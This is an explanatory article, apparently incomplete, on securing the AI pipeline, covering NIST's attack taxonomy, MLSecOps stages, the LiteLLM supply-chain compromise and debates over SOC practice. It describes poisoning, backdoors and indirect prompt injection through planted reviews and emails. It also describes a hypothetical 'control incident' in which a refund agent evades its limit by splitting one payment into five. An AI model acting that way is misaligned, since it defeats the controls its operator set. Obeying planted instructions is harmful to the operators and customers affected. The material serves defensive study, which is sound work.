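# Security Operations for the Full AI Pipeline, from Data Collection to End-User Applications

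## The AI pipeline, its threats and the work of security operations

Security operations is the continuing work of monitoring an organisation's computer systems, investigating alerts, and detecting and responding to attacks. Most large organisations give this work to a security operations centre (SOC), which consists of a team and its monitoring systems. The practice developed around office networks, servers and business software. Companies now also run AI models. The AI pipeline consists of these models, the data collected to train them, the machines that train and serve them, and the applications through which people use them. An attacker can reach the application through any part of the pipeline.

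Specialists disagree about how much of existing security practice applies to AI. Some regard AI as software and would extend organisations' existing controls to it. Others want a separate discipline with specialised tools. A third group would spend less on detection and more on limiting what a model can do, so that an attacker gains little from a successful attack. The disagreement depends on what a SOC does on an ordinary day, how a company puts an AI system together, and where in that process an attacker can interfere.

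### What a SOC does, and what it takes for granted

The SOC works from telemetry, the records that systems send to it. A login server records who signed in, when and from where. Firewalls log network connections, and monitoring software on each laptop logs which programs start. The SOC collects these records in one searchable store, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system.

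Detection rules run over the store. Each rule describes a trace that attacks tend to leave, such as fifty failed logins on one account followed by a success, or a word processor that opens a command line. A match raises an alert, and an analyst then does triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and what to deal with first. Even a rule with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's systems send a million harmless records a day and a rule wrongly flags one in a thousand, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Analysts get 1,000 false alerts a day. If ten records of real attacks arrive on the same day and the rule catches all ten, only about one alert in a hundred is real.

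When an alert is real, the SOC contains the attack by cutting the affected machine off the network, disabling the stolen account and blocking the attacker's address. During recovery, engineers remove whatever the attacker left behind, restore systems from clean backups and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Someone also writes a detection rule so that the same technique raises an alert next time.

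The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides cybersecurity into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026), NIST added "govern" in 2024 and rewrote its incident response guidance around the six functions in 2025. A SOC does most of the detecting and responding, but it depends on the other functions because, for example, an analyst can make little of an alert about a server that nobody has listed.

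That dependence points to the first of the SOC's working assumptions, that the organisation knows its assets. The SOC also assumes that software gives the same output for the same input, so an investigator can replay an attack and a rule that caught it once will catch it again. A third assumption is that a supplier can fix a flaw by finding the faulty code and shipping a patch.

AI systems make all of this harder. An ordinary asset list leaves out the datasets used to train a model and the models that data scientists download. A language model can give different answers to the same question. Unwanted behaviour in a model is encoded in its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, often billions of them, so engineers cannot trace it to a faulty line of code. More training may weaken the behaviour without removing it.

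In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and research to discuss incidents involving AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned that the usual monitoring of networks, individual computers and user accounts may not capture manipulated prompts, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by AI agents. They also warned that variable outputs make an incident hard to reproduce. These warnings are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's own conclusion that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete".

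### The pipeline, followed through one retailer

To illustrate the stages, suppose a retailer wants an assistant to handle customers' complaints. Its engineers download a language model from a public website and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case several years of support tickets. They then add retrieval, so that before the model answers, software fetches the relevant passages of the returns policy, the product page and its reviews, and the customer's order record, and puts them into the prompt. Finally, they connect a tool that lets the assistant issue refunds. This makes it an agent, a model that can take actions through tools.

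The pipeline begins with data collection, when engineers export the tickets, delete duplicates and card numbers, and mark the good replies. Customers wrote much of this text, so anyone who can open a ticket can contribute training data. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in August 2025, describes a subtler attack by an insider, who edits the settings file that controls how much data comes from each source. The edit changes an even split to 70/30 in favour of the less reliable source. Each record is still acceptable, so the standard validation checks may miss the change while the model gets worse.

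In fine-tuning, software runs the tickets through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make good replies more probable. The retailer starts from weights that someone else produced, so it inherits whatever is in them. Its data scientists also rely on open-source libraries, and a tampered charting library can send the training data elsewhere while still drawing charts as expected.

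The output is a package containing a large file of weights and some configuration. The team puts it in a model registry, which lists the versions and records which ones have passed their tests. Automated deployment takes the approved version from there. Anyone who can write to the registry can replace the file between testing and deployment.

In the next stage, serving, machines load the weights and answer requests over a programming interface. The application around the model assembles each prompt from the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved documents, and carries out any tool call in the reply. The prompt reaches the model as one sequence of text, and language models cannot reliably tell instructions from material they should only read. If a retrieved product review contains a sentence written for the assistant, the model may follow it as an instruction.

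The pipeline is also a loop, because the retailer saves conversations that customers rated highly and uses them in the next round of fine-tuning. Someone who has enough conversations with the model that show the behavior they want, and rates them highly, can therefore shift the next version without breaking into any system.

Pipeline stages often share infrastructure, so one stolen login can give an attacker access to several of them. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the systems used to build and deploy models, cites research by IBM's X-Force security team on widely used commercial platforms, including Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. According to that research, an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data, steal models and their data, and exploit production pipelines.

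### The classes of attack

The standard vocabulary comes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores inputs (a spam filter, a fraud check), from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

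Some attacks happen before the model is deployed. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker may want to make the model worse overall or, in *targeted poisoning*, to change its answer on a few chosen inputs. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct, so a reviewer who checks them finds nothing wrong. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger, so the model passes tests that don't include the trigger. In *model poisoning*, the attacker changes the model itself, usually its weights, instead of the data.

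A *supply chain attack* compromises something the victim gets from others, such as a code library, a dataset or a finished model. OpenSSF treats one variety separately as a *transfer learning attack*, in which the attacker publishes a model with a backdoor that survives when other people fine-tune the model. In *model skewing*, data that does not represent real use slowly distorts a model, for instance through the feedback loop.

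Other attacks need only access to the running system. *Evasion* uses an input crafted to make a model err. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that image classifiers mistook for speed limit signs. *Prompt injection* is text from an outsider that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. It is *direct* when the attacker types it and *indirect* when it arrives inside a document, web page or email that the model processes. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* describes an indirect form that spreads by itself, in which an email contains instructions for the model that reads it to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's address book. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a model bypass its restrictions. *Energy-latency* attacks are inputs that use an unusual amount of the operator's computing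 time.

The remaining classes are forms of theft. In *model extraction*, the attacker queries a model many times and trains another on the outputs, which copies the model's abilities without access to its file. *Model inversion*, or data reconstruction, recovers training data from the model's outputs. *Membership inference* determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which can itself disclose private information if the model was trained on medical records. *Property inference* reveals facts about the training set as a whole. *Prompt extraction* recovers the operator's hidden instructions.

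These names describe techniques, and attackers can use the same technique for different goals. The taxonomy has five categories of attack on generative AI: loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy, misuse, and supply chain. Prompt injection appears in the first four. The same planted sentence might stall the retailer's assistant, make it misquote the returns policy, leak another customer's address or write a phishing email. A SOC that records only "prompt injection" in its incident log omits the attacker's goal, which determines how urgent the case is.

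### Where the attacks fall

OpenSSF divides a model's life into nine stages and matches each stage with the relevant entries from a 2023 list of ten machine learning risks by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The first nine rows below follow that mapping and give one leading threat or group of threats for each stage. The assets and gains come mostly from the guide's attack scenarios. The tenth row, which covers the application, comes from the NIST taxonomy.

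| Stage | Asset | Main threat | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Architecture, access rules, choice of suppliers | Any of the ten, through a missing safeguard such as a limit on queries | An opening that later stages inherit |
| Data engineering | Raw data, labels, ingestion settings | Data poisoning | A model that errs in the attacker's favour |
| Experimentation | Downloaded models, notebooks, libraries | Transfer learning attack | Hidden behaviour that survives fine-tuning |
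| Pipeline development and testing | Training code, test datasets | Poisoned test data, backdoored training code | A bad model that passes its tests |
| Continuous integration (automatic building and testing) | Build system, software packages | Supply chain attack | Malicious code inside the finished product |
| Continuous deployment | Registry, model packages | Model poisoning by swapping the approved file | The attacker's model in live use |
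| Continuous training | Production data that returns to training | Data poisoning, model skewing | Gradual influence without a break-in |
| Model serving | The running model and its interface | Evasion, extraction, inversion, membership inference | Wrong decisions on demand, a copy of the model, personal data |
| Monitoring | Alerts, performance measures, monitoring models | Flooding or poisoning of the monitoring data | Cover for another attack |
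| Application and tools | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool permissions | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Use of whatever the agent may do, such as paying refunds |

OpenSSF lists supply chain attacks at eight of its nine stages, all but monitoring, and they are the only entry at continuous integration. The typical attack there is dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name close to that of one of the company's internal packages and the build system fetches the wrong one. This attack is not specific to AI, and conventional security teams already deal with it. OpenSSF's monitoring scenario will also be familiar to anyone who has worked in a SOC. The attacker sends statistically extreme but harmless inputs that repeatedly set off alarms, and staff learn to ignore the alarms before the real failure occurs.

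The map shows where experts think attacks could occur. It contains no incident counts, so a stage with four threats is not necessarily more dangerous than a stage with one.

The OWASP list holds up fairly well for classical machine learning when compared with the 2025 NIST taxonomy, which has close counterparts for most of the ten risks. NIST's index has no separate entries for transfer learning attacks and model skewing, but both amount to poisoning by a particular route. "Output integrity attack" is a looser label. OpenSSF uses it for both tampering with a model's answers and flooding its interface with computationally demanding queries, and only the flooding has an obvious relative in NIST's index, the energy-latency attack.

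The serious gap is that none of the nine stages includes prompt injection. OpenSSF chose to focus on classical machine learning, and the OWASP list it used covers such models. For the retailer, though, prompt injection is the threat that could most directly lose it money. NIST has been giving this threat more attention. The 2025 edition of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* added a section on the security of agents, and NIST released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. The draft (Hamin et al., 2026) still classifies attacks by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems and says that these attacks now have their own index. The text may still change, since NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

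### How the vocabulary grew

For a long time, software companies had one team write programs and another run them. DevOps, from "development" and "operations", joined the two through automation, so that code changes are built and tested automatically and can go live within hours. According to OpenSSF, security fell behind as companies treated it as a checkpoint at the end of a release, while the new automation gave attackers new targets in badly configured cloud services and unvetted open-source packages. DevSecOps responded by moving security checks into the design, coding and testing of software, which practitioners call "shifting left", and by making developers share responsibility for them. The working group behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) began working on DevSecOps in 2019, and OpenSSF dates the more detailed published accounts to around 2021.

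Machine learning had meanwhile acquired its own version of DevOps, called MLOps (machine learning operations), which Patel and colleagues date to 2015. It borrows the automation of DevOps and adds what models require: version control for data as well as code, records of experiments, and retraining when live data drifts from the training data. MLSecOps adds security to MLOps, as DevSecOps did to DevOps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, defines it as embedding security throughout the machine learning life cycle, and says it should protect the confidentiality, integrity, availability and traceability of data, software and model. The term was in use before the guides of 2025. OpenSSF took its stages from an MLSecOps reference architecture that the telecoms company Ericsson had already published.

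LLMOps, for large language models, and AgentOps, for agents, came later. The Cloud Security Alliance would include both in MLOps because all of it is machine learning. Patel and colleagues likewise treat LLMOps as a subset of MLOps in which the model, data and evaluation parts change but the pipeline's structure stays the same. However, a single label can hide differences in what teams must track. In the Alliance's own comparison, a team that runs a classical model tracks versions of the model and its settings, while a team that runs an agent must also track prompts, memory and connections to tools.

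Despite its name, MLSecOps overlaps only partly with the work of a SOC. It is chiefly a practice for people who build models, and OpenSSF argues that they need it because models keep changing and are hard to inspect. The guide's table of roles assigns the monitoring stage to a product security engineer and an AI engineer, and lists no SOC analyst at any of the nine stages. An organisation could follow the table and still have nobody on duty who knows what to do if the retailer's assistant starts paying out refunds overnight.

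On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Statutes, regulations and contracts already in force keep their wording, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

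The term "Super Intelligence" can mislead, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outdoes people at every mental task. Federal documents of late 2026 use the term simply to mean AI. For example, the abstract of NIST's 2025 taxonomy refers to challenges in the life cycle of "AI systems", and the abstract of the November draft has the same sentence with "SI systems". Office names have changed too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the Super Intelligence Security Center of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service.

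### Attacks on AI and harm from AI

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and withstanding attacks that use AI. Security operations for the AI pipeline falls under the first. Whether a SOC's analysts should let a model sort their alerts is a separate question that depends on different evidence.

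Security operations for AI must also cover harm that AI systems cause when nobody has attacked them. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their central distinction, between a cybersecurity incident, which targets a system or its information, and what the agencies call an "SI control incident". In an SI control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Actions that follow from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, because an adversary was behind them. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its general incident response guidance, with one part for cybersecurity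 incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

At the retailer, two refunds that look alike can fall on different sides of this line. If a customer hides an instruction in a complaint and the assistant pays out, the retailer has suffered an attack. If the assistant, with no such prompting, gets around its refund limit by splitting one large payment into five small ones, that is closer to a control incident. The first alert may show the SOC only that the retailer paid money it should not have, so the analyst needs the prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls to tell which happened.

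## The view that AI is software and existing security should be extended

People who would extend existing security to AI start with the parts of an AI system other than the model. Besides its model weights, the retailer's assistant has servers, passwords, open-source libraries, a database of orders and a connection to the payment system, all of which attackers have decades of practice attacking. These people think a company should first protect its AI with the controls it already has, such as patching, access limits and monitoring, and add special measures only where those controls fall short.

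### The case for treating AI as software

The security writer Bruce Schneier gave an early version of the argument in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay he published in May 2020 and reposted on his blog, Schneier on Security, in 2023. Researchers had already made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier mistook for a gun from any angle. Schneier asked what would happen if somebody broke into the computer and swapped the labels "gun" and "turtle". The classifier would make the same mistake, and the attacker would need no mathematics. The swap would work even on a classifier that no trick object could fool.

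Schneier based the general point on the history of cryptography. Academics have broken many ciphers on paper, but real attackers mostly target the computers and people around the cipher, because those are much weaker. He predicted that, similarly, most attacks on machine learning systems would not target the machine learning itself. Some models are open to extraction, but a thief will find it easier to hack the machine where the model is stored.

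Schneier also saw limits to the comparison. Someone who attacks a model through its queries is using the system as intended, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network and may scale better than hacking computers one at a time. His prediction also assumes that machine learning defences will improve until the surrounding software is again the weakest link. He was writing mainly about image classifiers, before companies connected language models to email and payments. His comparison of the effort each attack takes is less convincing for the retailer's assistant, because anyone can plant a sentence in a product review, whereas making the turtle took research skill.

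Jim Dempsey, who lectures on law at Berkeley, drew a policy conclusion from similar premises. *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) reports that his co-author Andy Grotto and two colleagues had urged NIST to treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks "unless proven otherwise", rather than put AI into a separate policy area. Dempsey's main example is vulnerability disclosure, in which outside researchers report flaws and the company checks, ranks and fixes them. CISA already requires federal agencies to have disclosure programmes, and Dempsey wants it to state that the requirement covers AI, which would avoid building a second system. He acknowledges that if AI is software, the rules already cover it and need not mention it, but many people will not realise this if the rules never do. He therefore wants the rules to name AI explicitly,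 at least in the short run.

*Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (Dempsey, 2023), a Stanford and Georgetown report, starts from the assumption that AI security is a subset of cybersecurity. However, it cautions organisations against making their existing security teams responsible for AI without more training and resources. It also suggests that AI vulnerabilities may have more in common with algorithmic bias than with ordinary software flaws, and that security staff should consult researchers who study bias.

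CISA takes a blunter position in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. Lai and Spring write that "AI is a type of software system" and, like any other, must be secure by design. CISA uses that phrase for products whose makers take responsibility for security from the first plan to the end of the product's life, and ship them with safe settings so that customers have little to configure. Lai and Spring want AI engineers to adopt several practices from the rest of the software industry. They say AI flaws should have CVE numbers, the public identifiers that let everyone refer to the same vulnerability. Software bills of materials, which are inventories of a product's components, should include models and their data, and programs that open model files should guard against hidden code in them. None of these practices requires new theory, and Lai and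 Spring complain that AI engineers have put them off.

In May 2026 guidance, CISA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK also "strongly recommend" that organisations fit the risks of agents into their existing security model, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. The agencies add that organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

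### One control in its ordinary form and its AI form

NIST is trying to turn this view into working documents. Its Cyber AI Profile adds AI considerations and a proposed priority to each outcome that organisations already work towards under the Cybersecurity Framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* points out that the profile adds to the framework rather than replacing it. NIST took comments on the December 2025 draft until the end of January 2026 and held three working sessions in the spring. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* because of the September executive order, still offers that draft and lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

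The control overlays are more detailed. They draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, in which each control is a numbered requirement such as "least privilege". A baseline is a standard selection of controls for systems of a given importance, and an overlay adapts that selection to a particular kind of system. To build the AI overlays, NIST matches the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy with controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailors them to AI. Organisations can choose whether to use the overlays.

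NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Only the predictive AI overlay has draft text, an outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. NIST intended to publish a fuller draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. But its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists nothing later than the outline as of its 20 October 2026 update.

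Control RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, is an example of the tailoring. In its ordinary form, it requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities at a frequency the organisation sets. Suppose the retailer has a predictive model that scores orders for fraud, and has chosen to scan monthly. Each month, a scanner compares the software on the retailer's servers with lists of known flaws.

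In the AI version, NIST suggests that the organisation scan when it deploys the system, after any significant change to the model or pipeline, and otherwise at intervals it sets according to risk. If the retailer retrains its fraud model on the 3rd of the month, it would no longer wait for the monthly scan. NIST also widens the scan's scope by asking organisations to consider how their existing tools can cover machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, short-lived computing resources, and the model files themselves.

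The new timing is easy to adopt because the retailer can have its pipeline start a scan after each retraining. The wider coverage is harder. A scanner can check a library's version against a list of known flaws, but a model with a backdoor has no version number that would reveal the backdoor. NIST tells organisations to consider model files but does not explain what a scan of one should look for.

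NIST's outline tailors eleven controls as examples. It adds explanation to all eleven and suggests an entry for a blank in one (RA-05), but it doesn't change the wording of any requirement. This supports the claim that AI fits within the existing catalogue. However, six of the eleven controls are outside the baseline that NIST assumes these organisations already follow, so the organisations would still have extra work to do to extend their existing security. The outline also covers predictive AI, which is probably the easiest of the five cases. NIST describes its list as incomplete and has asked reviewers whether the catalogue needs new controls.

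### The LiteLLM compromise

Supporters of this view have a good example in the March 2026 attack involving LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program send requests to hundreds of language models through a single interface. Developers usually get it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where it has 15 to 20 million installs in a typical week. Many users never chose it, because agent frameworks and other AI tools install it automatically as a component.

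The attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for security problems. Attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically as part of building each release. The company's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses that turned this into a disaster:

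- The build always fetched the latest Trivy instead of a fixed version, so it picked up the compromised one.
- All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read information meant for other steps.
- That environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases.

The scanner read the passwords and sent them to the attackers. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI, and soon afterwards they uploaded another, 1.82.8. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a user who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

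Both versions searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and environment variables, where programs often keep their keys to AI services. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that version 1.82.8 contained an extra file of a type that Python runs every time it starts. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) explains that the malware could therefore run even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

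The attackers may also have interfered with the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts. If so, users could not rely on the project's usual channel for news of the attack.

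Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital gives times that add up to almost three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes until the first report and a little over an hour from then until quarantine. This figure is probably the most reliable, because PyPI ran the site and carried out the quarantine. A security team checking for exposure should still use a wider window. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check.

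Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, though this doesn't measure the number of victims, since one company's automated builds can download a package many times a day. PyPI used the figure to estimate that 40–50% of installations accept whatever version is newest. At the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute, users would have installed LiteLLM roughly 260,000 times in that period, and 119,000 is about 46% of that total.

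### Which ordinary controls would have helped

Most of the remedies are standard advice for any software company. LiteLLM's developers could have run the scanner in a separate environment without access to the publishing passwords, and they have since begun to separate their build steps this way. They are also replacing long-lived passwords with credentials that expire quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless.

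Strictly locking Trivy to one version would also have helped. Developers often refer to a tool on GitHub by a tag such as "v2", but anyone with sufficient access can move the tag to different code. PyPI therefore recommends identifying the tool by a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact code.

Users also had good defences. A lock file records the exact version and fingerprint of every package an application needs, and the installer rejects anything else. LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official container image, a ready-made copy of the software with fixed versions of its components, were unaffected. PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that blocks packages newer than a chosen age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious versions, which PyPI quarantined the same day. Because a cooldown also blocks urgent security fixes, PyPI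 advises letting those through separately.

A conventional SOC could have handled much of the response without knowing how a language model works. LiteLLM published the name of the malicious file and the addresses involved, and analysts could search their file and network records for both. Affected users then had to replace every credential on the machine.

Some of this history is still tentative. LiteLLM's developers described the Trivy link as their current understanding and hired Google's Mandiant team to confirm it, although PyPI names the same cause. Datadog, which sells security products, also ties the attack to a campaign that hit several other developer tools, including the Python package telnyx, which received malicious releases three days later.

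The case supports the view that AI companies are exposed to ordinary attacks, but it also suggests weaknesses in ordinary security. The attackers got in through a security scanner, and any new scanner for AI models with the same access would be an equally attractive target. PyPI's estimate suggests that close to half of LiteLLM installations lacked a basic, well-known protection. Schneier had already conceded in 2020 that the profession was "still mediocre" at conventional security.

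### How often attackers use ordinary routes

A single incident cannot show which routes attackers usually take, even when considered with similar dangers such as malicious model files and AI servers left open to the internet. Schneier gives no figures for his forecast that most attacks will avoid the machine learning. Dempsey offers some expert opinion from the 2022 workshop behind the Stanford and Georgetown report, where some participants said that digital systems had so many other vulnerabilities that AI was not yet attackers' preferred target. All of them expected attacks on the AI itself to become more frequent. These were invited experts speaking before AI agents became widespread, so their impression is weak evidence about the situation in 2026.

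Any count of incidents by attack route would need careful reading because, as Dempsey notes, organisations rarely tell others about the AI vulnerabilities and attacks they discover. Public incidents are also likely to overrepresent ordinary routes. PyPI could time the LiteLLM attack to the minute because it keeps records of uploads and downloads, but if a planted sentence makes the retailer's assistant pay a refund, nobody may ever record it as an attack.

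### When every conventional control holds

The main objection is that an attacker can subvert an AI system without defeating any conventional control. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, gives an example. An agent monitors a company's email. An attacker sends a phishing message containing instructions for the agent, and the agent downloads malware. The attacker has stolen no password and exploited no unpatched flaw, and the agent has used only the access the company gave it.

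Familiar defences against hidden commands do not transfer well to AI assistants. In its January outline, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as security tools look for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in input such as a web form entry. This is reasonable for the predictive models the outline covers, and software can recognise database commands by their fixed grammar. But a command to an assistant can be an ordinary English sentence, such as "Please refund this order in full", and whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and where the assistant found it.

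Lai and Spring anticipated part of the objection. They accept that some AI-specific problems, such as evasion, will remain after engineers adopt all the standard practices, but they argue that these problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can also take over the computer it runs on, so a company with unpatched servers gains little from a more robust model.

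This is a good argument about what to fix first, but a weaker argument that existing security is enough. Many people who could never break into the retailer's servers can write a product review, and once the retailer has patched its servers and locked its packages, a review may be the easiest way in.

Supporters of this view can also reply that conventional security has long dealt with insiders who make mistakes or are tricked. Organisations limit what each employee's account can do, and they can do the same for an agent. NIST's outline applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving each training pipeline and model service its own identity with access only to specific data. The retailer could give its assistant a separate account with a low refund limit. The planted sentence would still work, but the attacker would get less money.

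Dempsey's phrase "unless proven otherwise" allows exceptions, and prompt injection is a strong candidate for one. A company could still use its existing security programme for the build system, the servers and the credentials, where the LiteLLM attackers did their damage. It would need additional protection where the model reads text from untrusted sources.

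## The view that AI needs its own security discipline and tools

People who want a separate discipline for AI security see prompt injection as one of several attacks that work through a model's normal operation and so get past conventional controls. MLSecOps is the best-known attempt to organise such a discipline. Its supporters want security staff who understand how models learn, and tools that inspect data, weights and prompts as well as code.

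### How AI differs from other software

If the retailer's fraud model approves stolen cards, the cause may be anywhere in several years of orders, and reviewers could read all the training code without finding a mistake. Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity White Paper* (2025) describes this as a blurred boundary between data and code, because training builds the data into the model.

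Outputs also vary, and Cisco points out that attackers can reuse a malicious prompt and get different results. Suppose a planted instruction makes the retailer's assistant pay a refund in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries it once will probably see it fail and record the assistant as safe. An attacker who tries it fifty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one refund, if the attempts are independent.

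Repairs are harder too. Further training on cleaned data costs more and takes longer than a patch, so the company may decide to leave the flaw in place. The company also has to repeat its earlier tests after retraining. A patch to the retailer's checkout page doesn't change its login page, but training can change weights throughout the model, so the new version might handle the planted instruction correctly but fail a test that the old one passed.

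According to IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC*, attackers can manipulate a model without anyone noticing, while it remains available, authenticated and compliant. For example, criminals might place hundreds of small orders to certain parcel lockers and pay for them honestly. The retailer's pipeline labels the orders as legitimate and retrains the fraud model on them. Once the model rates those lockers as low-risk, the criminals start using stolen cards. Throughout the attack, the servers run without interruption, every login is valid, and an auditor would find all the required controls in place.

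At this point the data scientists see worse results and adjust the model. IBM thinks that companies almost always treat such cases as engineering problems without asking whether somebody caused them. It blames the traditional SOC, which has no framework for attacks on AI, no telemetry that separates an attack from ordinary drift in the data, and no authority to intervene in the AI pipeline. This is a plausible account of how organisations behave, but IBM gives no incidents or measurements to support it. Fraud investigators will recognise the trick of building up trust before a theft, although a SOC would not normally handle it.

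### OpenSSF's six challenges

OpenSSF's guide lists six challenges for organisations adopting MLSecOps: distinct threats, the complexity of continuous training, opaque models, frequent retraining, provenance and reproducibility, and risk assessment. Some of these are new kinds of problem, but software companies have dealt with others for years.

Large models are opaque in a new way. An analyst can take apart a compiled program without its source code and slowly work out what each instruction does, but nobody can reliably do this for the weights of a large model. OpenSSF says that current methods of explaining models have limited ability to reveal hidden backdoors.

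The guide offers a partial remedy for safety-critical systems. The company tests the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer whose contents are protected from the rest of the machine. The environment then issues a tamper-proof statement of the model, dataset and score, and the deployment software accepts only models that score above a set threshold. This stops an employee from inventing a good score or leaking the test data. OpenSSF acknowledges that the model stays just as opaque and that one with a backdoor could still score well.

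Most of the distinct threats are also new in kind. Poisoning, evasion and model inversion exploit the way a model learns and answers, so they can succeed even when the code has no flaws. Model theft is only partly new, because it covers both extraction and the ordinary theft of a file.

OpenSSF adds that many defences are only probabilistic, which favours an attacker who can make many attempts. Security teams already use probabilistic defences such as spam filters and antivirus software. But programmers can prevent most SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, and nobody has found an equally general fix within the model itself for prompt injection or evasion.

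Continuous training and frequent retraining overlap a great deal, although the guide counts them separately. A company that releases ordinary software several times a day also has several teams working on one pipeline and too many changes for people to review by hand. It relies on automatic tests, version control and rollback, and OpenSSF recommends the same for models. But a bad change is harder to find in a model, because comparing two sets of weights reveals very little, while a reviewer can compare two versions of a program line by line. An attacker can also poison the data slowly, in batches that each pass inspection.

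Provenance and reproducibility are familiar problems in software that become much harder in machine learning. Software engineers can check some programs by building them twice from the same source and comparing cryptographic fingerprints. Machine learning pipelines are unlikely to produce the same model twice, so OpenSSF expects that companies will often need tests for "approximate" reproduction. These tests provide weaker security, since a tampered model might differ from the untampered one by less than the test allows. The data's history is also harder to trace when a model's earlier outputs are reused as training data, as they are at the retailer.

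Risk assessment is the weakest item on the list. Every security team struggles to measure risks and decide which to accept. Some of the trade-offs in the guide, such as accuracy against fairness, matter for AI governance but have little to do with attackers.

The case for specialists therefore depends mostly on opacity and on attacks that work even when the code has no flaws. The other challenges call for existing practices, applied more strictly by people who know how training works.

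### Who makes the case

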